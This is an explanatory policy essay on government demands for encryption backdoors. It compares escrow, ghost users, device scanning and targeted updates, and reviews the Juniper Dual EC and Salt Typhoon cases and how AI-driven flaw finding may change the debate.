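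These measures do not cover ordinary software flaws, and their stated purpose is to protect encryption that people still depend on. There is a case for some delay in cryptography, because replacing a weak cipher takes much longer than fixing a browser bug. But the NSA also breaks codes, and a right to see findings first would help it do that too. Industry and independent experts have objected that such controls would damage national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

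A similar rule for software flaws would probably not preserve many exploits, because software makers and foreign laboratories can also use AI to find them. A government could make one laboratory keep quiet about an iPhone flaw, but Apple might find it the next week. To keep the flaw open, officials would then have to make Apple delay the patch.

The last option is to make a company send special software to one suspect's device. The order in the San Bernardino case was an early version of this. Australia's 2018 encryption law goes further than American law. It lets the government compel companies to give technical help, including building new capabilities. It forbids "systemic" weaknesses but permits some that affect only a particular target. Britain can also require companies to help carry out hacking warrants.

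A targeted update does not need a flaw, so it would still work during the shortage that Green expects. It also does not affect other people's phones unless someone steals or misuses the tool. But people could no longer assume that an update from the maker is meant to protect them. If suspects and other worried users then turned off automatic updates, their phones would again have unpatched flaws of the kind AI had helped to remove.

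### What stands in the way of a mandate

Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies and reached some of the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In December 2024, after the break-ins became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. An FBI official also encouraged people to use encryption, though in the bureau's "responsibly managed" form. Congress would find it awkward to outlaw end-to-end encryption while the government's own security advisers recommend it to senators.

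Many former officials have also changed sides. Jim Baker led the FBI's legal case against Apple in 2016, and by 2019 he was arguing for strong encryption. Schneier lists him with several others, including Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA and the CIA, and the former defence secretary Ash Carter. Few of them still make policy, but their views make it harder for an administration to claim that only people who ignore national security oppose backdoors.

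*Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*, also argues that broadly limiting end-to-end encryption would have serious consequences for cybersecurity, commerce and government operations. It returns to the "least trusted country" problem. If companies give one government access, others will ask for it, and people's messages become only as safe as the least trustworthy of those governments allows.

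New demands for backdoors could fail because so many people use encryption. Green wrote in February 2025 that this was the biggest reason nearly all the past decade's attempts to restrict it had failed. In his view, a government can safely remove a feature that 1 or 2 percent of customers use, but would struggle to do so at 25 percent and could not at 50. Apple's encrypted backups were optional and little advertised, which made them an easier target than WhatsApp's default encryption.

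Green's explanation that mass adoption defeated the earlier attempts is hard to reconcile with his fear in 2026 that agencies had merely been content with the price of exploits. If he is right about mass adoption, a shortage of exploits could make officials much more insistent without making Congress any more willing to take encryption away from ordinary voters. He could be right about both if officials lost because so many people used encryption, and stopped asking because exploits were cheap. In that case, the most likely targets are new products that few people use yet and optional features like encrypted backups.

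## How safe could a mandated backdoor be when AI can search for it?

AI could find many of the mistakes in a backdoor's code, but an attacker with a stolen key or password could get in without exploiting one. The danger also depends on the design, because a key that opens everyone's messages is a much bigger risk than one that works only on a phone the police are holding. Opponents of backdoors have good evidence that foreign spies target such systems. Their argument is weaker when they treat security as the only issue, because the government hacking that many of them prefer also puts bystanders at risk.

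### Keys held in escrow

Escrow, the idea behind the Clipper chip, lets a third party recover the key to every message. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how this would work. The sender's phone encrypts the message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the recipient can decrypt it. To create the backdoor, the phone also encrypts a second copy of the message key with the public key of an escrow agent, such as a government office. As with Clipper, this copy travels with the message, and the agent can decrypt it for police who have a court order.

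In 2018 the computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed a narrower version for phones, called "self-escrow", in which each phone stores a locked copy of its own key and police need the manufacturer's help to unlock that copy. As Monteiro describes the plan, police would have to hold the phone for a set period before this worked, and the phone would display a notice that someone had tried to unlock it. Nobody could use the system to search millions of phones remotely.

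Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed a similar system without the waiting period or the notice. Police would scan a code on the seized phone's screen and get back an unlock code. The cryptographer Eran Tromer saw a way to cheat the system as soon as he heard it presented. A criminal who had stolen someone's phone could copy its on-screen code onto a rigged phone and let the police seize the rigged one. When officers typed in the unlock code, the rigged phone would send it to the criminal, who could then open the stolen phone.

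Savage argued that manufacturers already protect equally important keys, the ones they use to sign software updates. Green replied that a company might sign updates once a month, while unlock requests would arrive all the time and more employees would need access to the key. Savage suggested requiring several people to approve each use and keeping a record of it.

### The ghost user

In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ proposed leaving the encryption alone and secretly adding the police to the conversation. Before a messaging app encrypts a message, it gets a list of the recipients' devices and keys from the company's server. The server would add a police device to that list, and the target's phone would then encrypt a copy of each message for the police. Most apps notify users when a member or device is added, so the company would also have to change the app to hide that notification.

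Green answered the proposal in *On Ghost Users and Messaging Backdoors*. He thought the company would probably have to make this change in everyone's app, not only the suspect's. He also doubted that the method would last. Signal had already moved control of group chats from its server to users' phones, so the server could not add anyone without a member's approval. Researchers had also designed public records of users' keys that would expose a secretly added device. If other companies adopted these protections, the ghost user would stop working. A government that relied on it would then have to forbid the protections, preserving a known weakness for everyone.

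### Scanning before encryption

Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to look for child abuse images is the best-known example of scanning on the device. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would have computed a short fingerprint of it and compared that with the fingerprints of known illegal images. The fingerprint is supposed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the photo. After about 30 matches, Apple's servers would have run a second check, and then a person would have reviewed the images.

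Within 48 hours of the fingerprinting code becoming public, researchers had made different images with the same fingerprint. Ordinary photos can also match by accident. Preneel estimates that if the EU checked its citizens' selfies with Apple's method and reported anyone with a single match, it would wrongly report 406 million people in the first year. Requiring ten matches would reduce that to 69,000. Apple planned a higher threshold and more checks, so these estimates don't predict how its system would have performed, but they show how much it depended on those safeguards.

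Users also cannot tell from the fingerprints which images the scanner is meant to detect. A government could add a banned political cartoon to the list, and its fingerprint would look like all the others. Preneel and his colleagues have shown that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprinting system, is partly reversible, so outsiders might be able to reconstruct some of the images on a list, but doing so would also expose images of abused children.

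### An update for one suspect

In the fourth design, which the FBI wanted in 2016, a judge orders the maker to sign weakened system software for a single device. Green wrote in his post on ghost users that a government able to rely on targeted updates would use them instead of ghost users. An altered app could copy the suspect's messages before encrypting them.

Attackers already value signing keys. Abelson and colleagues point out that two well-known pieces of malware, Stuxnet and Duqu 2, used keys issued to legitimate companies. But a thief with a signing key still has to get a false update onto the target's device. According to a National Academies report that Monteiro cites, a stolen unlock key would be more useful to an attacker because it would open a seized phone immediately.

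| Design | Who holds the power | What an attacker must steal or subvert | Could outsiders detect its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Whoever holds the escrow key | The key, plus recorded messages or the phone | They could find the extra copy of the message key, but not tell when the agent unlocked it |
| Ghost user | The messaging company, acting on a government order | The server that lists users' devices, or someone who runs it | Sometimes, by comparing keys or examining the app |
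| Scanning | Whoever controls the list and the app | The list, or the images a victim receives | They could find the scanner, but usually not what it is looking for |
| Targeted update | The maker, acting on a court order | The signing key or process, and a way to deliver the update | Probably only by examining the suspect's device |

### The case in *Keys under doormats*

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts wrote *Keys under doormats* after Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to encrypted data. They included Green, Schneier and three of the four people who wrote *Lawful Hacking*, so some of the same experts argued both against backdoors and for government hacking.

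Their first objection was that escrow would undo a recent improvement in security called forward secrecy. Modern messaging apps use temporary keys and delete them, so someone who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. An escrow key that lets police read old messages would also let a thief who stole it read them. Apps often also use the temporary keys to check that nobody has altered or forged a message, so an agent who had one could write false messages in the sender's name.

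Abelson and colleagues also argued that backdoors would make software more complex and therefore harder to secure. When the NSA examined telephone switches with built-in wiretap access, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing. The access keys would also attract the most capable attackers. Engineers normally protect such keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people, but police want access too quickly for that to be practical.

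"Keys Under Doormats" suggested that the hardest problem might be deciding which governments should have access. If people in China use a British developer's app, must the developer give the Chinese police access? A phone maker could install a different key in each country, but the police would then lack the keys to phones brought in by travellers, which matter most in terrorism cases.

The paper could not prove that every possible design would fail, because no government had published one in enough detail to test. It called on officials to publish such a design. Savage's later proposal avoids the risk of remote mass surveillance, but the manufacturer would still have to protect its key. According to Monteiro, researchers on different sides of the debate, including Savage, agree that nobody has yet designed a system ready for billions of phones.

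### How someone changed the key to Juniper's backdoor

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen devices, which companies and governments used to encrypt connections between offices. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study that Green co-wrote, traced the problem to Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

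Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes each round. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output and multiplies *P* by *s* to produce the next secret number. The trick is that someone may know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take the output, *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. Juniper's devices revealed 30 of the 32 bytes an eavesdropper needed, leaving only 65,536 possibilities to try. In effect, *Q* was a public escrow key and *d* was the matching private key.

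Juniper said in 2013 that it was safe because it had chosen its own *Q* and used a second generator to scramble the output. But a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The laboratory that certified the product missed the error, and several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug also missed it at first.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q*. The intruder had to change only one other thing, the expected answer in a self-test. For about three years Juniper distributed software with a backdoor that the intruder's key could presumably open. The output still looked random, so no test of the numbers could have revealed the switch. Adding a backdoor to a product without one would have required much larger changes, which someone would have been more likely to notice.

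According to SecurityWeek, Juniper later told members of Congress that it had added Dual EC at the request of a customer it did not name. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* reported that Juniper's engineers knew about the weakness when they installed Dual EC. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, says that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to Dual EC and that, according to documents, APT5, a Chinese state-sponsored group, made the 2012 change.

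The Juniper case is an imperfect guide to a mandated backdoor. No law required Dual EC, and nobody has shown that anyone held the key to Juniper's original *Q*. An openly mandated system could publish its official key, so anyone could check whether a product contained the right one. But the NSA's idea of a backdoor for "nobody but us" failed here, and the attacker didn't need to steal the original key.

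### How Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap systems

The wiretap interfaces that Salt Typhoon reached are backdoors that CALEA openly requires. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that the Chinese hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. A list of surveillance targets is valuable to a foreign spy service because it shows which of its agents the FBI is watching.

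A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were not always the hackers' way in, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, the hackers were exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a backdoor let the hackers in than critics sometimes suggest. It supports the warning that such systems attract attackers better than the claim that they weaken a network's outer defences.

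The hackers got in with stolen but valid login details and, in several cases, through old flaws such as one in Cisco equipment that had been public since 2018, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. They did not need unknown flaws. Many of the systems kept too few records to show what the hackers had done.

The government has required access for three decades without consistently requiring companies to protect it. A report commissioned by CISA in 2022 warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but CISA kept it from the public for four years (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also requires companies to secure their networks, which privacy groups supported (EPIC, 2025).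 The commission later withdrew its safeguards. By September 2026 senators were proposing voluntary standards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

### What AI would change

AI will probably make backdoors harder to hide. A model that can read finished programs might well have found the error in Juniper's code, or noticed that *Q* had changed between versions. But it could not have told from *Q* alone whether anyone knew *d*, because a point chosen to create a backdoor looks like any other. To determine that, investigators need to know where *Q* came from.

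AI has already answered such a question about other numbers from the NSA. The agency supplied the "seeds" for several elliptic curves in a standard adopted in 2000 and did not explain how it chose them. The designers ran each seed through a scrambling function to produce a curve, so the NSA could not pick a weak curve directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency would have needed about a million tries to find one.

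In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that an internal Claude model had found the source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Human searchers had been trying variations of a joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. The NSA could in theory have tried many starting times, but the finding makes a deliberate trap much less plausible.

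The Juniper case does not show that the curves are strong. Juniper's version of Dual EC used P-256, one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda now thinks are probably broken or badly weakened. Anyone who could break that curve could calculate the secret value *d* from the two public points, without stealing it. An escrow system that relies on public-key cryptography has the same problem. If AI finds a weakness in the mathematics, anyone who knows how to exploit it may be able to calculate the escrow key.

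AI could help both sides when a backdoor is openly mandated. It could check a design for tricks like Tromer's before anyone built it, and look for coding errors in every new version. If Green is right that AI can remove nearly all the useful flaws from major software, it should also be able to remove most of the accidental flaws from a backdoor. That weakens the argument from complexity in *Keys under doormats*, which Green co-wrote when software had many more flaws than he now expects it to have.

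AI cannot remove access that the law requires, and better code doesn't stop someone from misusing a valid login. Suppose 2,000 police agencies can request access, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance a year of losing control of its login details. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent.

In 2021 Apple and Meta trusted forged emergency requests and gave customer details to the hackers who sent them. Some of the requests came from hacked police email accounts. AI could help companies spot such requests, or help criminals write more convincing ones.

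### The case for a narrow, audited backdoor

Monteiro argues that security arguments alone cannot settle the dispute. If engineers produce a safe enough backdoor, people who object only on security grounds will have no objection left. He sees the same problem in European law. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not require companies to keep the ability to decrypt messages, largely because this would endanger all users. One commentator thinks the ruling might permit a method that did not endanger all users.

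Cryptographers have been working on such methods. Green helped design one, ARLEAS, which would let police decrypt a message only after a judge approved the request and the system added information about it to a public record. The judge and the police could still abuse the system together, but they could not hide how often they used it. Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed making decryption possible but expensive. A government would have to spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars to start, and then $1,000 to $1 million for each message. The cost would keep out most criminals and make police choose their targets carefully, but it would not stop a rich foreign government.

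Monteiro also questions whether hacking is as safe as its supporters suggest. In 2017 someone stole 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite. The next year, extortionists threatened to publish what they said was code from the maker of GrayKey. More than 2,000 American agencies have bought tools for opening phones, which gives suppliers a reason to keep flaws secret. Monteiro imagines a law that bans these purchases and requires self-escrow instead. If the market for exploits shrank enough, users might be safer overall, yet the government would have a guaranteed way into every phone it seized. He does not recommend this, but argues that such a change would raise questions about privacy even if it improved security.

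The security gain is doubtful, because foreign governments and criminals would still buy exploits. American intelligence agencies would too, since self-escrow works only on phones they can seize. But Monteiro's wider point still holds. For instance, the strongest complaint about scanning everyone's photos is that the government would be searching people it doesn't suspect, which would still be true with a more accurate scanner.

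### Hacking compared with backdoors

| | Hacking | Mandated backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | Often high, especially for new phones | Usually low once the company has built it |
| Scale | Certain models and software versions, until a patch arrives | Every product the law covers |
| Oversight | A judge may approve the search, but the method usually stays secret | The company can count and challenge requests, but may have to keep them secret |
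| Harm to bystanders | Unfixed flaws and leaked tools expose other users | A stolen key or abused access route could expose everyone |

The high cost of hacking is partly a safeguard. If an agency pays $7 million for an exploit chain and uses it on 100 people, each target costs $70,000, so it has a reason to save the tool for serious cases. A backdoor that costs a few dollars per use would help a small police force far more, but it would also be far easier to use on minor suspects or political opponents. Wright and Varia's system is meant to restore that limit by putting a high price on reading each message.

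Backdoors could be easier to oversee than hacking. An escrow agent or manufacturer can refuse an invalid order and publish how many it receives, while police who hack a phone may not need any outside company's approval. But this depends on the law. Britain ordered Apple to keep its notice secret, and Green argued that such secrecy would force the company to mislead its customers about their security. He also thought outside experts would probably notice if Apple made a separate British version, which suggests that a secret order may not stay secret for long.

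The harm to bystanders depends on how widely a backdoor works. Self-escrow with a waiting period might well be less dangerous than a leaked exploit that can infect phones remotely. A central key to everyone's messages would be much worse than either. Unlike a mandated backdoor, an exploit stops threatening updated devices once the maker fixes the flaw, and AI is making those fixes faster.

If Green's forecast comes true, the exploit market will shrink whether or not Congress requires backdoors. The government could then no longer offer to reduce the number of secret flaws in exchange for guaranteed access, because users would already have the fixes. A new backdoor would add risk, and its supporters would have to show that it helped solve enough crimes to justify that risk.
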